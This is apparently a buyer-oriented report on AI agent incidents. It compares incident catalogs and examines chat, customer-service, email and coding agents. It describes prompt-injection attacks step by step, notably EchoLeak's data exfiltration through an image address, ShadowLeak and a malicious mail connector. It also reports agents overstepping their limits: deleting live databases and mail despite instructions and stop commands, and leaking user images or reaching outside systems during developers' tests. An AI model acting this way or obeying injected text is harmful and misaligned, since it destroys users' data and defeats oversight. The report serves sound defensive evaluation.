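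|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 27 | 4 | 21 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 67 |
| Developer evaluations | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 21 | 2 | 30 |
| Tool supply chain | 9 | 17 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Enterprise | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 17 |
| Browser | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 17 |
| Personal assistants | 9 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| Payments and trading | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Several agents | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
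| Customer-facing | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Cloud operations | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 82 | 21 | 25 | 27 | 27 | 17 | 199 |

Unchecked authority means an agent did roughly what its user asked but took a serious step that would normally need confirmation, such as publishing a private file. Goal overreach means the agent went beyond the limits of its task to pursue its goal.

Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 incidents, or 34%. Excluding the 30 incidents from developers' evaluations, which don't involve products in use, raises the coding share to 40% of the remaining 169. The tool supply chain is second among those 169, with 28 incidents, but this category covers tools and plug-ins that many kinds of agents can load. Enterprise and browser agents follow with 17 incidents each, or 10% of the 169.

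The causes also differ between products. Injected instructions account for 15 of the 17 enterprise incidents and 12 of the 17 browser incidents, but only 27 of the 67 coding incidents. In another 21 coding incidents, the agent acted on the wrong database, file or other target, which happened in only four incidents across all the other settings combined. Defending a coding agent against prompt injection alone would therefore not address most of the recorded coding incidents.

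The bottom of the table is much less informative. Customer-facing assistants have only five incidents, but ROGUE-AI leaves out bots that only give bad advice, so the low count doesn't show that these products are safe.

The catalog contains 63 incidents from 2025 and 136 from 2026, up to October. Incidents with no attacker rose from 13 to 77, while those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Part of this increase may come from wider use of agents or closer press attention, and the counts alone can't separate these causes from a higher failure rate.

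### Demonstrated attacks and realized harm

The mix of incidents depends on the type of evidence. Wang and colleagues found that 88 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products involved an adversary, and that 76 were prompt injection. Of the 72 incidents of harm in the wild, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. Data loss was the most common harm in the wild, with 32 incidents.

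Researchers look for attacks because they can design, repeat and publish them. An accidental deletion usually becomes public because somebody lost data and complained. Since the two groups of failures were found in different ways, their relative sizes don't measure how likely an attack is compared with an accident.

Wang and colleagues do not publish a count of the 72 harms by setting, but their other totals set limits on how many involve coding agents. Wrong targets caused 23 of the harms. Only 4 of the catalog's 25 wrong-target incidents lie outside coding, so at least 19 of the 23 must involve coding agents. Disregarded instructions caused another 7 harms, and only 2 such incidents in the catalog lie outside coding, so at least 5 of the 7 involve coding agents. Coding agents therefore account for at least 24 of the 72 harms, or a third. Allowing for the other causes, they account for at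 most 42.

By the same totals, enterprise agents can account for at most 4 harms in the wild, because 15 of their 17 incidents are prompt injection and the whole catalog contains only 2 harms in the wild with that cause. Browser agents can account for at most 7 and personal assistants at most 8. No other setting can reach 24, so coding agents lead in realized harm as well as in the overall count. Most of the enterprise and browser entries show what an attacker could do rather than what has happened to a customer.

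AIR can be split in a similar way. Kumar and colleagues sort records by how the event became public. The middle column of the table covers the whole registry, and the last covers only cases in which a generative system itself took the action.

| How the event became public | All records: realized / total | Generative agents that acted: realized / total |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 92 / 110 | 44 / 56 |
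| Safety failure with no attacker | 87 / 92 | 34 / 38 |
| Weakness disclosed to the vendor | 2 / 199 | 2 / 164 |
| Research demonstration | 3 / 86 | 1 / 78 |
| Total | 184 / 487 | 81 / 336 |

The full registry includes 44 records about physical systems such as vehicles, and 43 of them involved realized harm. A comparison of office software should exclude these records because they make up about half of the realized safety failures.

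The two catalogs use the phrase "in the wild" differently. ROGUE-AI applies it to any harm in the real world, with or without an attacker. AIR applies it to attacks and attempted attacks, and puts harm without an attacker under safety failures. Comparing their "in the wild" totals directly would therefore be misleading.

Even after allowing for this difference, the catalogs differ in how often attackers were involved. In ROGUE-AI, 86% of harms in the wild involved no attacker. In AIR, only 34 of the 81 realized harms by generative agents (42%) were safety failures. The inclusion rules probably explain much of the gap. ROGUE-AI excludes incidents in which a malicious owner used an agent to attack others and counts attack campaigns from threat reports separately. AIR has a category for misuse and includes events from before 2025. The finding that most harm involves no attacker is therefore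 well supported for agents working for honest users, but it doesn't hold across all events in which an agent helped cause harm.

### Why AIID gives a different ranking

Deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or voices) are the largest group in AIID's records for 2025. ChatGPT is the most-named tool, but it appears in only 35 of 346 incidents, or about 10%. This ranking differs from ROGUE-AI's but doesn't contradict it, because AIID includes scams and other misuse of image and voice generators, which ROGUE-AI leaves out. Deepfake generators are also outside the seven deployment types compared here.

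Another total cited for 2025 is 362 incidents. AIID files an incident under the date it happened, so late additions can raise the 2025 total after the year ends. The extra 16 most likely come from a later count, although merged duplicates or a different cut-off date could also change the figure. An annual total should include the date of the count.

Counting by name is also a problem because a name can refer to a model, a product or a company. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes a deletion to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in Cursor. The event would be counted under Claude if records were sorted by model, but under Cursor if they were sorted by product. AIID lists ChatGPT users among the people harmed when OpenAI's agents reportedly posted their images to outside websites. A search for "ChatGPT" could return that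 incident even though the record attributes the posting to other agents.

Wang and colleagues counted incidents by company and found 53 involving Anthropic, 50 OpenAI, 22 Google and 17 Cursor. One incident can count for several companies. They suggest that the figures follow the size and openness of each company's user base. The totals for Anthropic and OpenAI also include incidents from their own evaluations. The counts are therefore a poor basis for choosing a safer vendor.

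### Harm during developers' tests

AIID lists the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an incident, but it is better counted separately from production incidents because the agents were being tested, not in ordinary use. Their access depended on how OpenAI had built the test, so it is a poor guide to the permissions of coding or browser agents on sale. The relevant measure of exposure is also different, since it is the number of test runs rather than of users or ordinary tasks.

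Some catalogs mix these events with production incidents. ROGUE-AI labels the setting separately from the evidence, so it can count a test that harmed an outsider as harm in the wild. It attributes 10 of its 72 harms in the wild to goal overreach, but only 6 incidents outside developers' evaluations have that cause. At least 4 of the 72 therefore happened in evaluations, which leaves at most 68 production incidents.

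The separate count still matters to the companies and public bodies whose systems an escaped agent might reach. AIID's entries from 2026 include tests by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in which models reportedly got into the systems of real organisations. These organisations had not bought or deployed the models, so they could not have prevented the harm by restricting the access they gave to AI products.

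## Judging general-purpose and customer-service assistants

A chat assistant that only returns text can't delete a database or send a payment, yet ChatGPT is the tool named most often in AIID's 2025 records, partly because so many people use it. In October 2025 OpenAI said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, and estimated that 0.15% of them had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week, so even a very low rate of bad replies would harm many of them. The actual rate is uncertain. The upper end of Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of harmful conversations about self-harm is eleven times the lower end.

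The reader also supplies the access that the assistant lacks. A lawyer can file an invented precedent in court, and a patient can take the wrong dose. AIR has 36 records in which a person acted on a system's output, and 31 of them involved realized harm. One of the 31 is a research demonstration that led to more than 30,000 genuine downloads and ended up in companies' code repositories.

These 36 records describe who acted, not which product was running, so they can't be read as a count of text-only assistants. AIR's label for low autonomy is also a poor guide to how safe assistants are. Among the events in which a generative system took the action, Kumar and colleagues label 83 "assistant", the lowest of their four autonomy levels. Only 7 of the 83 (8%) involved realized harm, but the other 76 were research demonstrations or disclosed weaknesses, and the label excludes every case in which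 a person did the damage after reading an answer.

That person is also the main safeguard. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compare the Replit deletion with a conversation from February 2023, in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. The journalist could close the window, but the founder using Replit learned of the deletion only afterwards. The safeguard also tends to weaken with use. Earlier research that they review found that people who check automated recommendations come to accept them without proper scrutiny.

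### Harmful and false advice

Courts have confirmed some of the clearest examples of false advice, because lawyers included the output in their filings. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was.

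The most serious claims concern suicide. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods of suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Four were over deaths by suicide, and three were from people who said ChatGPT had caused or worsened delusions and other psychological harm.

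OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply to the Raine suit that month. It argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts before he began using it, and that he had broken its terms of use. The dispute is therefore largely about causation. Chat logs can show what the assistant replied, but not what the user would have done otherwise.

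By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths, so the right outcome label is "alleged". An insurer or buyer who relies on the suits should check their current status in the court dockets.

### Conversations that become public

People tell chat assistants about their health, their marriages and their employers' plans. The access scale measures what a system can reach, not what its operator keeps, so an assistant can be rated "text only" while its operator keeps a large amount of private material.

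Sharing features have exposed some of that material. When a user shares a conversation, the operator typically creates a web page at a long address that a stranger could not guess, but anyone who has the address can read the page. If a search engine finds the address and the operator has not told search engines to exclude such pages, the conversation can appear in search results.

In July 2025 Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's results. The users had ticked a box that made the chat "discoverable", but many had probably not understood what this meant. OpenAI withdrew the option within days and worked with search engines to remove the pages. The following month Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's assistant, Grok. Grok's share button published them without warning users that search engines could list them. Both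 cases resulted from decisions about the product and required no attacker or model error, so testing the model's answers would not have revealed the problem.

Conversations can be exposed through stolen credentials as well as through sharing features. In 2024 a user reported finding unfamiliar chat histories in his ChatGPT account, which looked at first like a leak between customers. The AI Incident Database links to OpenAI's explanation that someone had taken over his account and logged in from Sri Lanka. If OpenAI is right, the cause was a stolen credential, and changing the share button would not have prevented the incident.

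### Promises made to customers

A customer-service assistant answers customers on a company's behalf, so the company can be liable for a wrong answer. The standard example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel.

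Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that Moffatt could have read the correct policy, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer has no reason to know that one part of the site is more accurate than another. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

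The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate. It did not find that the chatbot had made a binding contract, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The sum was small, but a company that gives the same wrong answer to thousands of customers could owe much more. Companies can also lose money without any legal claim, as Cursor did when its support bot invented a login policy and customers cancelled their subscriptions.

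### An assistant that could reset passwords

The Air Canada chatbot could describe a refund but not issue one. Meta gave more authority to High Touch Support, its AI-assisted tool for people locked out of Instagram, which could send a password reset link to an email address.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, explains the failure. The system should have checked that the address a person supplied matched the one on the account. A bug in "a separate code path" prevented this check, so the link went to whatever address the person gave. Whoever received it could set a new password and log in, unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

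Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) puts the total at 20,225 people. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, just over six weeks later. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* describes the total as a maximum, because some of the people who used the links may have been the real owners. In its letter, Meta makes the same point about the 37 users in Nebraska.

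Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* cites a New York Times report that the flaw affected about 34,000 users. Roughly 20,000 of them had their accounts compromised, which is consistent with Meta's figure. Thousands more had their usernames changed or temporarily lost control of their profiles.

The attackers probably did not need to trick the chatbot, although many reports described them as doing so. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) describes videos in which attackers used a VPN, a service that hides a user's real location, to appear to be near the account's owner. They then asked the assistant to link the account to their own email address. Meta blames a bug and maintains that the tool itself "functioned as intended". The company has an interest in not blaming its AI,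 but the videos are consistent with its explanation. If nothing behind the assistant checked the email address, an ordinary web form connected to the same code would also have sent the links to it.

Fixing the check in the software that sends the link is a better solution than making the model stricter, because the check gives the same result however an attacker words the request. Meta has promised to fix it before relaunching the tool. A stricter model might have refused some of these requests, but an attacker can reword a request until the model complies.

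The case also shows a weakness in the four-level access scale. Sending an email counts only as "write or send", but a reset link works as a credential, so sending one to the wrong person gave away the whole account. The victims also didn't have to use the assistant themselves. The attackers' targets included the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force, as well as short usernames that thieves could resell.

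Meta's first statement was much more reassuring than its later filings. TechRadar's *Meta patches flaw that allowed MetaAI support bot to hand out password* quotes the company as saying that "There was no breach of our systems" and that people's accounts remained secure. Someone classifying the incident from that statement alone might have recorded a weakness with no victims. When a law requires a company to notify the authorities, the notice is usually a better source than the company's public statement.

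### User images in OpenAI's research environment

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) quotes the company's post, which reports "53 instances to date" and calls this "not an appropriate use of this data". The links were not publicly listed, and the hosting providers had removed most of the content. Infostart's *Itt a baj, az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája privát felhasználói képeket töltött fel* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not specify whether each instance was a single image or an upload that might contain several.

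Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* reports that the agents were working in OpenAI's research environment, where they had access to training and evaluation data. The leak should therefore be classed as harm during developers' tests, although headlines could suggest that ChatGPT itself published the pictures. It is not evidence that the ChatGPT that customers use will post images elsewhere, but it does show what can happen to an upload after the conversation ends.

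The images came from accounts whose settings allowed OpenAI to train on their data. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, reports that OpenAI first removes account details and then uses a filter to strip out names, contact details and account numbers. This protects users, but it also harms them because the company can no longer link an image to an account and so can't tell the people affected. Removing a name also does little to protect someone whose face is recognisable in a photograph. OpenAI would not disclose whether any of the images showed real people.

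The company says the leaks predate the safeguards it added after the Hugging Face breach, but it has not given dates. Its count may rise, since the review of its agents' behaviour is expected to last for months.

### Placing a given assistant

A buyer should find out how long an assistant's operator keeps conversations and uploads, whether it trains on them, and which internal systems can read them. OpenAI does not train on data from business, enterprise or developers' API accounts unless an administrator opts in, but consumers have to turn off the setting "Improve the model for everyone" to keep their data out of training. An employee who pastes a contract into a personal ChatGPT account may therefore lack the protection their employer has paid for.

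The simplest way to test what an assistant makes public is to share a harmless conversation and open the link in a browser that is not signed in. The tester can then check whether anyone can open the page, whether it carries an instruction to search engines not to list it, and whether deleting the chat also removes the page. A business that doesn't need public links can ask whether an administrator can turn them off.

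**What can the assistant change?** The operator should be able to list every action the assistant can start, such as resetting a password, changing an address or issuing a refund, and identify the software that checks each request. An auditor can set up two test accounts and use one to ask the assistant to change the other. A refusal is weak evidence of safety, because a differently worded request might succeed. A better test is to send the forbidden request directly to the software behind the assistant and confirm that the software rejects it. If the assistant is connected to a mailbox, a stranger can reach it by sending an email.

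The harm an assistant's error can do depends partly on who relies on the answer. An employee who uses the assistant to draft a letter can check the draft against the customer's file, but a customer who asks about a refund usually has only the assistant's answer and the company's website. If the assistant answers questions about prices or rights, the company should test it against the current policy, especially the exceptions and deadlines, and decide in advance whether to honour a wrong answer. If the public can type freely, some users will be children or people in crisis, even on a site that sells plane tickets. The operator needs to know how the assistant replies to them and how quickly a person can step in.

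## Judging assistants that read and send email

An email assistant can run on the same model as a chat assistant, but it works inside its user's mailbox, where it reads private data, processes text from strangers and can usually send data out. Researchers have repeatedly shown that an attacker can use this combination to steal mail. However, most of the losses that users have reported happened without an attack, so a buyer has to check both how well an assistant resists attacks and how it behaves when nobody is attacking it.

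### Why a mailbox can leak

A mailbox typically holds contracts, invoices and personal messages. Access to it can also give access to other accounts, because many services send password reset links by email. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, imagines a message with instructions for an assistant to forward its owner's password reset emails to a stranger and then delete them from the inbox.

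An attacker can email such a message to the owner, but an attacker who hides instructions in a web page has to wait for an agent to visit it.

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", uses "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can use untrusted content to give the assistant an instruction to send out the private data. When an assistant meets all three conditions, the theft succeeds if the model follows that instruction, and no developer can yet guarantee that a model will refuse. Removing any one of the conditions prevents the theft even if the model follows the instruction.

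Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email bot, and each way of satisfying it has a cost:

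| Property removed | How Meta's email bot would work | What its user would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted inputs | It processes mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment with no sensitive data | Any use on the real mailbox |
| Changes and outside communication | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Unattended replies to new contacts |

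Removing private data is hardly an option for a mail assistant, because it needs to read the mailbox to do its job. Trusting only certain senders helps, but a criminal can take over a colleague's account, and an honest colleague can forward a stranger's message. Restricting what the assistant can send out is therefore usually the most practical choice.

Willison's framework is concerned with stolen data, whereas the third property in Meta's also covers changes such as deleting messages. An assistant that can read and delete mail but has no way to send anything out can't leak the mailbox. An attacker could still use it to destroy messages, so Meta's rule would require supervision.

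Meta counts the properties within a session, which begins with a fresh context window (the text a model can process at once). A new session removes an attacker's text only if the assistant hasn't saved it in its long-term memory.

### EchoLeak: a leak without permission to send mail

In January 2025 the security company Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Office programs, by sending one email. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak and published it on 11 June. Reporting for Fortune, Goldman (2025) called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim did not have to click anything. Kumar and colleagues give the event their lowest autonomy label because the victim still had to use Copilot for the attack to work.

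Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim's research:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email that read like an ordinary business request. It had no malicious attachment, and Microsoft's filter for injected instructions did not flag it.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched the employee's mail and files for relevant material and retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents.
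3. The model followed the instructions in the email. It took the most sensitive details from the retrieved material and wrote them into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The program displaying the answer tried to load the image automatically. This sent the address, and the data inside it, to the attacker's server.

Two more defences should have prevented the last step. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed one way of writing them. The program also loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, so the attacker routed the image through it. The email included an instruction not to mention the email in the answer, so the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

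According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot could not send email on its own. It needed only the "read private data" level on the four-level access scale. A buyer who had checked its sending rights would have wrongly concluded that it could not leak data. Outside communication includes anything that makes a computer contact an outside server, such as loading an image or previewing a link.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip embedded images and the overlooked link format from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to limit Copilot's use of outside messages. Willison lists 17 products in which researchers found similar leaks between April 2023 and June 2025. He reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could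 leave. He warns that people who combine tools from different suppliers can't rely on a vendor to block it for them.

Microsoft rated the severity of the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores measure what an attacker could do with the flaw, not whether anyone has used it. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild, as reported in SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, so EchoLeak counts as a demonstrated attack with no known victim.

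Microsoft's statement deserves some weight because the company runs the servers involved. But Microsoft is also describing its own flaw, which remained unfixed for about four months after Aim reported it. Customers could not easily have checked the claim, since a successful attack would have left little for them to notice.

Newer models appear to resist this attack. Wang and colleagues rebuilt EchoLeak offline, and none of the models they tested leaked the data. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged the injected request as an attack and refused it. Across twelve rebuilt injection attacks on shipped products, including EchoLeak, five current models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. The attacker's text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with logs, so in many sessions the model received the instruction and did not carry it out. Of the 8 attacks the team reran on an older model, GPT-4.1-mini,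 5 succeeded.

This is real progress since Willison wrote that a model would very probably obey such a request. But the attacks in these tests were already public, so newer models may have learned to recognise them, whereas a criminal would try new wording.

### Later attacks on connected mailboxes

ShadowLeak used the same combination against ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports, while it was connected to a user's Gmail. The researchers sent an email with visually hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, they reported success in every repeated test. Because these tests were controlled, ShadowLeak is also a demonstrated attack.

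In EchoLeak, the data left when the employee's own program requested the image. In ShadowLeak, Deep Research made the request from OpenAI's servers, so the leak might not appear in the user's browser or in the monitoring software on a company's computers. An employer therefore can't assume its existing security tools would detect a leak from an assistant that runs on someone else's servers. It needs to find out whether the vendor logs the addresses the assistant contacts, and who can read that log.

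An attacker can also tamper with the connector, the software that links an assistant to the mailbox. Many assistants load connectors through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets them use tools from other publishers. Wang and colleagues recreated a case in which a malicious mail server secretly added a recipient to outgoing messages. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna sent mail through it in all three sessions.

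The team acknowledges that such tests measure the connector more than the model, because any message sent through the connector counts as harm. A more cautious model would therefore offer little protection. A filter that searches incoming mail for hidden instructions wouldn't help much either, because the attack works without them. A buyer should find out who publishes the connector and who can change it after installation.

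### Losses without an attacker

In the best-known loss of mail, an assistant running on the open-source agent program OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails after it lost its user's instruction to only suggest deletions. The user was Summer Yue, whom the AI Incident Database identifies as Meta's AI alignment director.

Wang and colleagues report that the assistant lost the instruction through context compaction. When a long task fills a model's context window, the agent program replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Yue's restriction was lost in this step, but the assistant could still delete mail because it still had access to the account. The mail service had no record of the restriction, which she had given in a separate chat. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential does not establish which actions the user has authorised.

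Wang and colleagues identify the long inbox as the hazard in this case. A trial on a mailbox with fifty messages might never fill the context window, so the assistant could behave perfectly until its owner connected it to the real account. Repeating the restriction might help, but it is a weak safeguard, since agents in the team's tests, which mostly involved other kinds of task, still caused harm in 67% to 80% of sessions after the user's message restated the restriction.

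According to the AI Incident Database's title for the case, the agent continued "despite stop commands". The program passes a command typed into the chat to the model as more text, and the command may arrive after the program has started the next action. Closing the program or revoking its access at the mail provider doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

An assistant can also cause problems after the user disconnects it. In AIID's Incident 1675, an AI personal assistant called Instinct reportedly summarised a product founder's emails after the founder had cut off its access to Google. The incident's title describes the emails as "retained". Disconnecting an account normally cancels the token that lets a program fetch new mail, but it does not delete the copies the program has already made.

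Sending messages can also cause harm when no attacker is involved. AIID's Incident 1776 reports that Meta's Muse agent shared a seller's home address and arranged an unexpected pickup in Toronto. The entry rests on a single report and concerns a sale rather than email, but many mail assistants also hold their owner's address and can make arrangements with strangers. Completing a sale may require sharing the address, so the owner has to decide when the assistant may share it rather than forbid it entirely.

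Following the Rule of Two might have saved Yue's emails, although Meta states that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. Her assistant could read mail from strangers, access private data and change the mailbox, so under the rule it should have needed approval before deleting anything. The rule would not have helped with Instinct's retained copies, because it limits what an agent can do in a session, not what its operator stores.

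### Comparing thefts with accidents

Attacks on mail assistants have better technical evidence than accidents do, but the accidents have known victims. Prompt injection accounts for 9 of the 15 personal-assistant incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalog, but at most 2 of those 9 caused harm in real use.

The registry of Kumar and colleagues shows a similar pattern. Among generative systems that acted at the "assistant" level, where the registry places EchoLeak, 1 of 57 weaknesses disclosed to vendors involved realized harm, compared with all 4 failures that had no attacker. This is weak evidence of the size of the difference, because 4 is a very small number and the group includes assistants with no mailbox access.

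The record captures deletions better than thefts, so these figures don't show that thefts are rare. A user will probably notice that 200 emails are gone, but may never find out that an attacker has copied some. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak were both designed to leave the victim unaware. Nobody has published an estimate of how many thefts the record misses.

An attacker can also keep trying. Willison is suspicious of security products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade. If a filter has a 5% chance of missing each attack email, independently of the others, an attacker who sends 20 different emails has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Accidents don't adapt to a defence, so a low rate of successful theft in tests is less reassuring than a similarly low rate of accidental deletion.

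### Checking permissions, deletion and sending

A mail provider controls what an outside program can do through scopes, which are named permissions that the user or an administrator grants. The consent screen lists them when someone connects the assistant, and the provider's account settings usually show them afterwards. The main scopes for Gmail and for Microsoft's mail service divide the powers differently:

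| Scope | Read messages | Delete messages | Send messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail: gmail.readonly | Yes | No | No |
| Gmail: gmail.modify | Yes | Only by moving them to the bin | Yes |
| Gmail: full access | Yes | Permanently | Yes |
| Microsoft: Mail.Read | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft: Mail.ReadWrite | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft: Mail.Send | No | No | Yes |

The Gmail scope that lets an assistant archive and label messages also lets it send them. Google has no scope that allows drafting but not sending, so a "drafts only" setting in a Gmail assistant depends on the assistant's own software. With Microsoft, an administrator can grant Mail.ReadWrite and withhold Mail.Send. The assistant can then prepare drafts but can't send them, although it can delete mail.

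Other scopes can also let messages leave the mailbox. A program with only Microsoft's MailboxSettings.ReadWrite scope cannot send mail directly, but it can create a rule that forwards incoming messages to another address. An administrator should also check whether a scope covers one person's mailbox or every mailbox in the organisation, since Microsoft offers both.

EchoLeak showed that data can leave without an email being sent, so this needs a separate test. A tester with a web server can ask the assistant to display an image from that server, then check the server's log for a request. If one appears, the assistant or the program around it can contact an outside address. The tester can repeat this with link previews and, if the assistant browses, with an ordinary web page. A log with no requests is evidence only about the channels the tester tried.

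If the assistant needs to send mail, the business can require a person to approve each message. The approval screen should show the full text, the attachments and every recipient, including anyone on BCC. It should show the message as the connector will send it, because a malicious connector could add a recipient after approval. In tests by Wang and colleagues, five models caused no harm when a simulated user approved only actions the task called for. Real users are less consistent, and Meta warns that they may confirm a request without reading it.

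Testers should try deletion on a mailbox of invented messages, large enough to trigger compaction of the assistant's context. The tester gives the assistant a restriction at the start, such as suggesting deletions only, and checks the mailbox at the end, since the assistant's own report may be wrong. If the assistant has permission to delete, the tester should also delete some messages, try to restore them and find out how long the provider keeps them. Gmail normally removes messages from the bin after 30 days. The tester should also try to stop the assistant halfway through the job, from a phone as well as a computer, to see whether the owner could interrupt it in time.

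The last test checks what the assistant can still recall after it loses access to the mailbox. Before disconnecting the assistant, the tester sends the mailbox a message containing an invented fact, such as a meeting with a fictional supplier, and asks the assistant about it. After withdrawing access at the mail provider, the tester asks again in a new conversation. A correct answer means the assistant still has the message or something derived from it. The vendor may also keep copies that the assistant no longer searches, so a wrong answer doesn't prove deletion. The customer therefore needs the vendor to state in writing how long it keeps messages, summaries, stored memories and backups after a disconnection, and how to have them deleted.

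## Judging coding agents with repository, shell and database access

A coding agent usually works through a shell, the command line that developers use to run programs. It can delete files, install software, change cloud servers or empty a database, whereas an email assistant can destroy the messages in one mailbox. This broader access helps explain why coding agents rank first in the agent catalogs in total incidents and in realized harm. Most of the harm happened without an attacker, often during routine work such as running tests.

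*What Breaks When LLMs Code* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) traces the danger to a change in what coding tools do. Earlier tools suggested a few lines of code, and the developer decided whether to keep them. An agent edits files and runs commands itself, so a mistake can change a live system before anyone has checked the agent's work.

Credentials extend the agent's reach beyond the developer's computer. A program that uses a database needs its address and a password, and developers often keep both in a text file named .env in the project's folder. An agent that can read the folder can usually read this file too, even if nobody meant to give it the password. In one case that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, a developer asked Claude Code to find out why part of an application was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the computer for credentials, found some in a .env file and put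 them into a web request, which left them in an outside service's logs.

The high count probably has other causes besides access. Developers use agents heavily, can often tell which command caused the damage, and report faults on public pages. Companies don't routinely publish the details when an AI assistant in HR misfiles a complaint.

### How a test run reaches a live database

Software teams normally keep at least two databases: a live one with customers' records and a test one with invented data. A setting in the project gives the address of the database to use. Automated tests need the same starting data every time, so they often empty some tables, fill them with samples and clear them again afterwards. This is harmless in a test database, but if the setting contains the live database's address, the same commands erase customers' records.

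The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* describes such a case from July 2026. Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, had asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to generate sample data for testing on his own computer. By his account, three steps led to the loss:

1. The agent ran the project's test suite.
2. It then started a cleanup, which used the address stored for the test database. That address led to the live one.
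3. The cleanup ran the command TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE, which empties the table of users and every table that refers to it.

The final command doesn't mention the live database, so a reviewer who saw only that line might have approved it. A person who ran the same tests would also have lost the data. But a developer who knows about such a setting can avoid the tests, while an agent that hasn't checked the address may run them whenever it checks its work. An instruction to delete nothing is also a weak safeguard, because running tests doesn't look like deletion. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of shared database when they recreated the Replit incident.

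Changes to a database's structure carry a similar risk. The AI Incident Database lists a report that a Claude Opus 5 coding agent reset a live database while working with Prisma, a tool for making such changes. Resetting a database is routine in development, where the data are disposable.

### Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, tried Replit's coding agent in July 2025 and described the results on social media. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. According to Wang and colleagues, Lemkin had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission, and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the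 production credentials, so the database accepted its commands.

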